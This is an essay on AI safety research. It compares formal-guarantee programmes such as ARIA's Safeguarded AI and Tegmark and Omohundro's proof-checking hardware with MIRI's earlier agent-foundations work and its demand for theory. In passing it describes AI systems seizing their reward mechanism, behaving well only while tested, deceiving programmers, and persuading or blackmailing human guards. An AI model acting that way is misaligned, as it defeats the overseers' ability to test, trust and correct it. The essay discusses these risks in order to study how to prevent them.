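# Guaranteed-safe AI programmes and the pessimists' demand for theoretical guarantees

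## Who the pessimists are and what the new programmes promise

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems far more capable than the people who build them. Some of the researchers who have worried about it longest think that present methods will probably fail on such systems. For years they put their hopes in theory. They wanted a mathematical account of why a superhuman AI would behave well, and they wanted it before anyone built one. Their main institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has since dropped most of that work and campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development. Meanwhile the UK's public Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has begun to fund work on mathematical safety guarantees for AI, which can look like a continuation of the pessimists' earlier demand for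 theory.

### Testing a system and proving something about it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an AI system can go wrong without malfunctioning. Its designers may specify the wrong goal, because a formal statement of a task tends to differ from what they meant. Or they may specify the right goal, but the system may learn a different one. For example, a system rewarded for good work can collect the reward by doing that work or by taking control of whatever hands out the reward. Both faults matter more as systems grow more capable, because the cleverer side has a large advantage in a conflict of interests.

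Developers look for such faults mostly by testing. They ask people to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and then fix the faults this reveals. Red-teaming finds real faults, but testers who find none may have missed some. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day.

Tests can also yield numerical estimates. According to the same paper, if a self-driving car covers a million miles and the test driver never has to intervene, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is slightly optimistic, because a car that fails on average once in a million miles still has about a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers who get used to self-driving cars may start to drive more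 aggressively around them. An AI system that can tell a test from real use poses a worse problem, because it could behave well only while it is being tested.

Formal verification is a different way of gaining confidence. Suppose a program stores a message of *n* characters and sends back the first *k* when a user asks for *k*. If the programmer forgot to compare *k* with *n*, a user who asks for too many characters receives whatever lies next in memory, perhaps somebody's password. A tester would try some values of *k*, but if *k* can be any 64-bit number, there are about 18 quintillion values, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

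A proof that the program is safe must cover all the values at once. Suppose the program starts with *i* = 0. Before each read, it stops if *i* = *k* or *i* = *n*; otherwise it reads the character at position *i* and adds one to *i*. Since *i* starts at 0 and only grows, it is never negative. Since it grows by one at a time and the program stops at *n*, the program never reads past position *n* − 1. So every read falls inside the message, whatever the user asked for. In formal verification, people (or, increasingly, AI systems) write the program, the property to be proved and the steps of the argument in a language precise enough for a small checking program to confirm each step.

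The result is guaranteed only if *n* really is the length of the message, the compiler translated the program faithfully and the chip works. It also covers only one property, so a program that never reads outside its memory can still send a message to the wrong person. For an AI system that acts in the world, the assumptions must also cover the relevant parts of the world, and somebody has to write down what counts as harm.

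David Dalrymple (2023), the software engineer who launched ARIA's programme, argued in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* that a property checked in only some of the situations a system can meet may fail in the others. Only an argument about all of them, he wrote, can rule that out. He hoped for a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. He did not expect a proof that no catastrophe will ever happen, since nobody knows enough about the world to exclude an unlucky coincidence.

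A person can reject testing as insufficient and want a theory like the one civil engineers developed, without wanting a machine-checked proof. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this mainly by learning why bridges stand up.

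### The pessimists, and how MIRI left technical research

The pessimists are researchers who think that aligning superhuman AI is unlikely to succeed with present methods. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky listed his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level). Much of his argument rests on the claim that people must get alignment right on the first attempt with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He does not ask for certainty, and says in the preamble to the copy on MIRI's site that he is not talking about ideals of "provable" alignment. Many people in the field disagree with him about the odds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that some researchers now think most of the work is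 done.

Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by MIRI's own account, he had realised that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to that problem instead. From 2013 to 2018 its research was mostly foundational mathematics. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives six problem areas:

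- corrigibility, or how to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off;
- an idealised theory of how an agent should make decisions;
- reasoning under logical uncertainty, for instance about a mathematical claim that the agent has not had time to work out;
- how a self-improving agent can rely on the reasoning of a more capable successor ("Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge);
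- world-models realistic enough to include the agent itself;
- how a system could learn what people value.

This research is called agent foundations, after the later title of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It dealt with powerful agents in general, since nobody knew how engineers would build one and there seemed to be time. MIRI's page for the agenda said such systems might be many decades away.

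That sense of leisure did not last. In 2017 MIRI added a more engineering-heavy line of research, much of it unpublished, to look for a new basis for AI that people could align and that would not depend on today's machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was unsure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he said the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline. His verdict did not extend to agent foundations, some of which the same update singled out for praise.

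MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). It formally announced the change in a strategy update early in 2024. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI's staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to hold back the most advanced AI. MIRI made broad public communication and policy change its top priority, and started hiring for a technical governance team, which studies matters such as how regulation could work in practice. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

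MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it and its agent foundations team would be "parting ways" and that the team's members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it a separate group under MIRI's financial umbrella, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

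Soares and Yudkowsky said they gave up on theory because they thought time was running out, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they had come to trust testing instead. If they were right that safety needs such theory, it still does, even though the team no longer exists.

MIRI has kept to its new course. Its main effort in 2025 was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and at the end of that year MIRI (2025) described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, along with "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million and classed $2.3 million of that as research, though this category includes most of its governance work. In autumn 2026, MIRI's updates page carried policy memos, including one on the Chinese government's statements on AI governance, and the launch of a channel for AI news and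 analysis.

### The new programmes, and why they look like a successor

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is the name Dalrymple and colleagues gave in a 2024 paper to a family of approaches that aim to equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a procedure that checks the system against both. The paper's authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. ARIA is backing one agenda within the family, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and now advises it; Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, runs it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's goal since a revision in May 2026 has been to build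 open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, control systems and models, with cybersecurity as the main field of application.

The resemblance to MIRI's old work is strongest in Dalrymple's list of August 2023, which names thirteen core problems of AI safety and describes how Safeguarded AI would deal with each if the plan proved feasible. Several of these problems had concerned the pessimists for years. Corrigibility heads MIRI's agenda of 2014, and "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with quite different goals to seek the same means, such as power and resources, is one of the premises of *AGI Ruin*. Others now treat the list as a summary of the pessimists' outlook. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) uses it as its catalogue of "orthodox" alignment problems and counts the research agendas that address each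 one. It finds 29 agendas on goals that fail to carry over to new situations, 6 on corrigibility, and none on the problem that a plan powerful enough to matter may be too complex for humans to check. The absence of any on the last problem is odd, since Dalrymple proposed checking such plans by formal proof.

Dalrymple's plan also relies on one of the two pieces of public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020. This is infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner has considered. The plan uses it to represent uncertainty about what humans will do.

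The shared list of problems and the borrowed framework mainly show that Dalrymple had read the pessimists and taken them seriously. They do not establish that his programme would satisfy them, or that it still pursues what he listed in 2023. To anyone who knew MIRI for its mathematics and its distrust of testing, Safeguarded AI still looks like a continuation of MIRI's work, because it is a public programme with a mathematical plan, a list of the old problems and £59 million. The timing adds to this impression, since the programme started and the GS AI paper appeared in the same year that MIRI's agent foundations team left.

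### Three tests

The resemblance has to hold in three respects before anyone can call the programmes a home for the pessimists' demand.

To answer the pessimists, a programme has to work on the problem that worries them, which is a system that is smarter than its makers and has acquired goals nobody chose. It can do this directly, by finding out how to give such a system acceptable goals, or indirectly, by finding ways for people to use the system safely whatever its goals are. Software that attackers cannot break into is valuable under almost any view of AI, but a programme could produce a great deal of it without learning how to make a superhuman system safe.

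The two camps also have to hold to the same standard of evidence. Both think that passing tests is not enough, but they agree less on what would be. GS AI researchers want a guarantee, relative to a stated model, that an outsider can check. Yudkowsky would accept far less than certainty if he had good reason to believe that the system will not kill everyone. A correct proof about a model that omits the decisive danger would meet the programmes' definition on paper but would not give him that reason. An explanation of why a certain kind of mind stays safe as it grows more capable might persuade him, even without a certificate.

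Agent foundations was a small field that depended heavily on one employer, MIRI, and its researchers had to look for other support once MIRI withdrew. A funder could keep that research going by hiring the same people or paying others to work on the same questions. If a guaranteed-safe AI programme instead gives its grants to software verification specialists for work on secure code, it may meet its own goals but leave the problems on MIRI's 2014 list unfunded.

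## What the pessimists ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they want a mathematical proof that an AI is safe before anyone runs it, although the pessimists have a reputation for demanding one. MIRI was already denying this in 2013, when most of its research was mathematics. The reputation does have some basis in their older writing and in their belief that the first attempt at a dangerous system has to succeed.

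### A bar of fifty per cent

In the copy of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky begins by explaining what he means when he calls alignment lethally difficult. He would accept a powerful AI that did one "pivotal" job, large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof, certainty or an exact match with human values. If there are any survivors, he writes, the builders have solved alignment. He would accept any method that gives "justifiable cause to believe" that the system will not kill everyone.

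He sets the bar so low because he thinks almost all the difficulty is in reaching it. In his view, anyone who could bring the risk clearly below 100 per cent could probably get it under 5 per cent with slightly more effort. That makes much more sense if people lack a few decisive ideas than if safety comes from a long series of small improvements. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained those ideas.

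Yudkowsky's example of such an idea comes from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function called the sigmoid, which weakens the training signal as it travels back through many layers. Researchers later switched to ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it works much better. They needed the idea and many chances to try it, but not a proof that it would work. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first dangerous AI with methods equivalent to sigmoids.

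The fifty per cent figure also applies specifically to a race between AI developers. Yudkowsky assumed in 2022 that careful developers could not simply hold back, because within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even odds are a great improvement on near-certain death, but they would be a terrible gamble for a government that could halt development instead, as MIRI now urges governments to do. So the figure shows what Yudkowsky would count as success in a race, and it is a poor guide to the risk he would permit. MIRI has since published another edition of the list, with a new introduction, that keeps both the figure and the disclaimer about proof.

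On the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof about how an AI will behave in the world depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. They give an example from computer memory. Suppose somebody proves, from the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. An attacker can still change it by rapidly rewriting cells 1 and 3 on either side, which disturbs cell 2 electrically. This attack, known as rowhammer, works because real transistors do not behave exactly as the proof assumes.

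They add that they approve of society taking justified risks, though they give no figure for a risk they would accept. They object that building a superintelligence with present knowledge would lead to disaster by default. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not one with faulty seatbelts. Some of the disagreement about what they are asking for comes from different expectations. A person who expects AI to turn out well unless something unusual happens will hear "give us good reason to think we will survive" as a demand for near-perfect safety, while a person who expects disaster will hear it as a minimal request.

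### What MIRI used to say about proof

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, used examples from cryptography to explain what proofs cannot do. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor very large numbers. People called such systems "provably secure", but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which the formal definition of security had left out. Other attackers have worked out secrets from a computer's power consumption. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2009 researchers broke a signature scheme whose four-page security proof, published two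 years earlier, contained an unnoticed error.

Muehlhauser expected worse trouble with AI, because nobody can be sure that a formal definition of "friendliness" covers everything people care about. He still thought proofs were necessary. "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work," he wrote, though he said engineers might need to verify only the top layer of control.

A footnote to the same post lists remarks by Yudkowsky that had contributed to the reputation. In December 2008 he wrote that programmers should create a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct or provably not catastrophic, and that he saw no other way to hit such a narrow target. Muehlhauser interpreted Yudkowsky as wanting proofs about the inside of the AI, not about its behaviour in the physical world.

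A reader of MIRI in 2008 or 2013 could fairly conclude that it wanted proofs, but not that it expected a proof to make an AI safe. By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer insisted on any method, and in the preamble to *AGI Ruin* he calls a risk well below fifty per cent "a nice luxury". It is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about what safety requires or had just given up hope of getting it.

### What the mathematics was for

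In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), MIRI described extensive testing as essential but not sufficient, and gave a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell as the reason. They used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead of using the board's capacitors, which human designers rely on, one design used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had wanted a circuit that worked anywhere, and had tested the designs on a simulated board without radio waves, they would not have noticed the problem. A proof about the simulated board would not have revealed it either. The purpose of MIRI's research was to understand how a powerful search works, and why anyone should expect it to find only acceptable solutions.

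To find the gaps in that understanding, MIRI asked what people would still be unable to do if the problem were far easier. One example was a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to robotic factories and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. MIRI claimed that nobody knew how to write the program, even though it wouldn't require defining human values and computing power would be no obstacle.

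A comparison with an easier task shows what is missing. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could consider every hypothesis about the box up to some level of complexity, discard those that contradict what it has seen, and choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. It would never need to look inside a hypothesis, because the predicted score is all it uses. (If the box can be broken, the best plan is probably to open it and fix the score.)

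A program meant to make diamond is not given a score for how much it has made. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the ones that form diamond. It would also have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, when its old description of a carbon atom no longer matched anything in the model. More computing power does not help, because nobody can say what the computer should compute.

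MIRI drew a parallel with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. No computer could run it in practice, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion decades later, did not play that way. But Shannon had shown what a chess program has to do, and someone who knew only what Poe knew could not have started to write one.

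This kind of mathematics tests the researcher's understanding more than it tests the machine. Someone who believes they understand a goal such as "make diamond" tries to write down a procedure for it, and in doing so finds what they don't understand. MIRI kept this purpose when it moved towards engineering. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, told potential recruits that the new work would suit people who thought "becoming less confused" was a sane way to approach alignment, and who wanted to tackle those confusions with software and experiments.

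### The Löbian obstacle

The problem in MIRI's work that looks most like a demand for proof concerns an AI that rewrites itself or builds its successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it with what they called tiling agents, which approve successors very like themselves, so that the same pattern of decision-making repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky presented a draft of their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* in 2013, where he explained that proof might matter because small risks add up. He was not after "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

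Suppose each change an AI makes to itself has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining its goals. The chance that its goals are still intact after 1,000 changes is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. After 10,000 changes it is about 1 in 22,000. By contrast, if the axioms are true, a correct proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. Yudkowsky therefore thought that something like proof might suit certain changes an AI makes to its own code, at least early on, because a computer chip is far more predictable than the outside world.

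Suppose an AI reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and acts only when it finds a proof in T that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that will follow the same rule. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do; if it could, it would have little need for one. But it knows that the successor will have a proof in T that each action it takes serves the goal.

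Suppose the successor is to run a dam, and let P be the statement "opening gate 3 at noon will not flood the town". Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". The parent knows that if the successor opens the gate, then □P. What it wants to conclude is P. For that it needs a proof in T of

□P → P,

which means "if T proves P, then P is true". This looks like very little to ask of an agent that already relies on T. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P.

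The proof of the theorem constructs a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P. T is strong enough to carry out every step of the argument that follows.

1. If T proves S, then T proves "if T proves S, then P", because the two are equivalent. T also proves that it proves S, since anyone can check a proof mechanically. Putting these together, T proves P. So □S → □P.
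2. By assumption, □P → P. So □S → P.
3. But "□S → P" is equivalent to S itself. So T has just proved S.
4. Since T proves S, it also proves □S, and by step 2 it proves P.

In the dam example, the parent can therefore rely on the successor's proof about gate 3 only if T already gives a proof that the gate is safe to open. To approve the successor, the parent would have to go through the successor's possible decisions and find the proofs itself. The designers also cannot add □P → P to T for every P, because Löb's theorem would then give proofs of false statements such as 0 = 1, making T worthless.

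The AI faces the same obstacle in trusting its own future self, which will also act on proofs the AI has not yet seen. The parent can avoid this by reasoning in a stronger theory, with an added axiom that T's theorems are true, which lets it trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can then trust only a successor that uses a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

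They learned from this work that a natural account of trust, "I accept my successor because it follows my rules", fails once someone writes it out exactly. The work also exposed two harder problems, which the paper did not solve. First, new evidence can lower a probability but cannot undo a theorem, so a successor that reasons with probabilities may come to reject what its parent approved. Second, an agent with limited computing time cannot search for the best possible action, and a rule of accepting anything good enough does not constrain its choice enough.

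None of this guarantees that an AI would be safe. The result concerns an idealised reasoner, and Yudkowsky wrote that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". Even a complete solution would show only that the successor keeps the parent's goal, which could be a harmful one such as covering the Earth in paperclips.

Some readers doubted that the work was useful. One commenter on the draft objected that people might build AI in any of perhaps ten billion ways, and asked why this model should be relevant to the one they chose. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted a first formal version of the problem so that others could say exactly what it failed to capture, and that he was not predicting the obstacle would block anyone. Later research partly supports both of them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle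 does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, which fits the commenter's doubt about the model's relevance. But Armstrong did not show that such agents keep their properties, and Demski and his co-authors were still sketching basic results of that kind twelve years after the draft. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, suggested leaving the obstacle aside for systems short of superintelligence by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed.

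MIRI used proof-checking software in some of this research, but the aim was still to understand the theory better. In a reply to reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, MIRI described a project that used HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, to write out an idea about self-trust. Its first stated objective was "shoring up our theoretical understanding".

### Proof, explanation and good reason

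People who say that testing is not enough may want any of three things, and the pessimists have been associated with all of them.

Some want a proof, from stated assumptions, that the system has some safety property. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, held this view in the same year that Muehlhauser was warning about its limits. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), from Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, describes proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing that a system is safe. He made the case again with Max Tegmark in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Dalrymple's proposal for a guaranteed bound on the probability of catastrophe, relative to a model of the world, also falls into this category. Neither Omohundro nor Dalrymple is a pessimist, since both think they see a way to solve the problem.

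Others want a theory that explains why a certain kind of mind would be safe and would stay safe as it became more capable. MIRI's researchers were looking for such a theory from 2013 onwards, and this is what Soares meant by becoming less confused. The theory would probably contain theorems, as probability theory does, but nobody would have to run a proof checker on the finished AI.

Since 2022, Yudkowsky has demanded a good reason, from any source, to expect survival, and he and Soares make the same demand on their book's website.

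One of these can exist without the others. A computer might find a proof millions of lines long that nobody understood, and the computer's owners would have no idea what to expect if one of the proof's assumptions turned out to be false. Doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without an agreed theory of how they work, but they had good reason to expect their patients to wake up, because nearly all earlier patients had. The pessimists do not think a record like that can exist for the first superhuman AI.

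### The case that they want a guarantee after all

A sceptic can accept everything Yudkowsky says about proof and still argue that he asks for a guarantee in practice. The argument starts from the first critical try. Yudkowsky allows that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, whose failures will not kill anyone. But he thinks some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, will appear only in stronger systems. If deception appears about halfway through these problems, he reasons, about half of them will first appear after the AI has begun to deceive. He also expects capabilities to rise quickly, so several safeguards may fail at about the same time.

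If that is right, good test results in safe conditions are weak evidence of how a system will behave in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could check a much smarter system's plans, or get by with a system too weak to be dangerous. The remaining option is an argument, made in advance, that covers situations nobody has observed. Dalrymple asked for much the same kind of argument.

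Even a tolerance of fifty per cent total risk can require each change to be very reliable. If an AI will change itself 1,000 times and each change carries the same independent risk, that risk must be below about 1 in 1,440 to keep the total below a half. Showing this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would take more than 4,000 trials of each change without a single failure, and nobody can run such trials when a failure would be fatal. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument applies fully here if the risks are independent, but they may not be. If the early changes go well because the design is sound, the later ones are more likely to go well for the same reason, and the total risk is lower than it would be if the risks were independent.

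The sceptic is right that the pessimists ask for evidence that testing cannot supply. But they do not necessarily need a certificate, because a good enough explanation would also cover situations nobody has seen. The ReLU example fits this reading better, because Yudkowsky hopes for ideas that "just work and are robust".

An imperfect certificate might still satisfy Yudkowsky. Suppose a verifier certifies that a powerful AI has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing catastrophe according to some model of the world, and suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the model includes everything that matters. Even if catastrophe is certain whenever the model is inadequate, the total risk is at most 40 per cent plus 1 per cent of 60 per cent, or just under 41 per cent. That meets the standard in *AGI Ruin*. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the model is inadequate, so a stricter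 proof would hardly reduce it. To persuade Yudkowsky, the builders would have to give him a reason to believe the 60 per cent estimate.

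## The case that guaranteed-safe AI answers the demand

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI think builders could supply such a reason. The builders would write down everything their proof relies on, and experts could challenge it before anyone switched the system on. Advocates also value proof because it still holds when the opponent is cleverer than the people relying on it, which no amount of testing can guarantee.

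### Proof as the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro make the boldest claim, calling their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*. They start from the fact that nobody can prove a falsehood, however intelligent they are. A superhuman AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail a human guard, but it cannot produce a valid proof that 7 is even, and a short, simple program can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. They would therefore fit dangerous machines with secure hardware that checks for a proof of safety before the machine does anything.

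Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design, make and spread a deadly virus. Under their scheme, the AI that designs molecules would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. Data-centre chips would not run an AI program without a safety certificate, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without their own proofs. The software would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification, and the machine checks the proof before running the program.

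Tegmark and Omohundro use Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no other approach is enough. By this theorem, a statement that holds in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if no proof of a computer's safety exists, there must be a way to make the computer unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find it. They accept that a system could be safe without anyone having written down the proof, but its users would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

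The inference works for a machine with finitely many states, because checking every state it can reach would be a proof, and someone could in principle do that. But the theorem sets no limit on the proof's length, and even one kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The theorem also applies only to a description of the machine, and rowhammer attacks work because real memory chips don't behave exactly as described. So the argument gives engineers a reason to prefer designs with short proofs, but it does not show that such designs exist for everything people want an AI to do.

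Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to learn how to do a task, then have AI tools rewrite what the networks learned as ordinary software that a computer can verify. They do not expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks directly, because the networks' insides look too messy. AI could write the program and its proof, but not the software that checks the proof.

### Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

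Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had proposed a different plan a year earlier. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) asks how to build an AI that would, without causing a catastrophe itself, end the "acute risk period", during which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AI. This is close to the "pivotal" job for which Yudkowsky would accept even odds, so Dalrymple started from a task that the pessimists had set.

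Dalrymple wanted to separate three activities that usually happen inside a single trained network. One group of AI services would help people describe how the world works and what they want from it. Another part would use those descriptions to make plans, and a third would act on the plans in real time. He cited MuZero as evidence that this separation need not weaken the system. MuZero is a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it, and it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. This evidence is modest because Go has a few fixed rules and, as Dalrymple noted, nobody had trained MuZero's model to be readable by humans.

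The separation also doesn't depend on keeping any part of the system weak. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Eric Drexler with the idea of building safe AI from interacting parts with separate jobs. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them.

Dalrymple's plan rested on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: people can train a world model that is accurate enough for the job and that a group of humans understands as well as they understand existing science.
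- Deontic sufficiency: people can find a set of measurable features of the future such that keeping all of them within limits makes human survival very likely, and such that it is possible to do so.
- Model-checking feasibility: clever AI can speed up a formally verified checker enough to be useful, while affecting only the cost of the check and never its correctness.
- Time-bounded optimisation: people can give an AI a task with a time limit, so that it does well without fixing the world in one state for good.

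He was confident of the last and thought the others plausible. If any of them failed, he expected people to notice before deployment, so that the attempt would end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". People seem likely to notice if the checker fails, because it would run too slowly. It is less certain that they would notice a failure in the world model, because an omission does not slow anything down.

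A commenter on the post used a thought experiment to explain part of the plan, without defending it. A powerful AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, without having any other large effect on the world. People first build a layered model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They treat it as a large set of possible worlds, hoping that at least one is close to reality. They then ask for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and a proof that it very probably delivers the strawberries in all of those worlds. If the policy contains a hidden scheme, the scheme should do visible harm in at least one of the worlds, and the proof will fail. The commenter warned that finding such a policy might amount to building and aligning an AGI, and that a much smaller example ought to be possible if the idea was sound.

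In March 2024 Dalrymple noted that his thesis for ARIA had made the post largely outdated, but he still considered Safeguarded AI an architecture of this kind.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives a definition broad enough to cover several research agendas, and an appendix states it formally. A policy π takes everything the AI has observed and done and gives the probability of each possible next action. A world model *m* takes the state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A safety specification ψ assigns to each policy and model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone is hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system is guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range, for instance ψ(π, *m*) ≤ 0.001.

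The model gives a set of distributions because some things have no known probability. Suppose a warehouse robot shares the floor with people. The probability that a worker will step backwards in the next second is unknown, but the model can allow any movement at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier must then show that the robot is safe whichever way the worker goes. The paper proposes this approach to represent people without a detailed theory of human behaviour. However, a model that allows too much may leave the robot no safe option except to stand still.

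One of the paper's more practical examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security holes. The world model consists of the inputs users may give the program and the powers an attacker may have. The AI is a language model that writes the code.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. At level 4, someone has proved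 that the models are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The earlier proof about a program that sends back part of a message came close to level 5, since it needed no model of users.

Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so even with a perfect grasp of physics, people would still have to learn those facts from data. One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

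The paper suggests that building a model of the world may be easier than looking inside an AI to understand how it makes decisions, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. If that comparison carries over to other areas, people could understand what a powerful AI's actions would do without understanding how it chose them. The authors say that which task is easier will differ from one area to another, and that only experience can settle it.

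The levels for specifications run from 0 to 7. Below level 3, people either use no specification, rely on a panel of human judges, or write rules in ordinary language for an AI to interpret. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as "the robot does not collide with anything". Level 4 uses formal logic for the top-level rules but lets neural networks decide what counts as, say, a person. At level 5, AI assembles a specification from parts, each of them audited by humans. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and level 7 would include everything people might want in every context.

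The authors require that a specification of this kind, unlike the rewards developers often use to train AI, be possible to satisfy completely, at least in theory. Once the chance of a collision is below the limit, the specification gives the AI no reason to seize more resources to push it lower. An AI rewarded for every extra unit of some quantity, by contrast, always has a reason to get more.

The paper's appendix also tries to define harm. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome below some default level of wellbeing and a different action would have led to a better outcome. The authors call this a starting point, and admit that using it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". Dalrymple did not think such a plan needed level 7. In a comment on his 2022 post, he proposed a property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and leave everyone with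 enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living.

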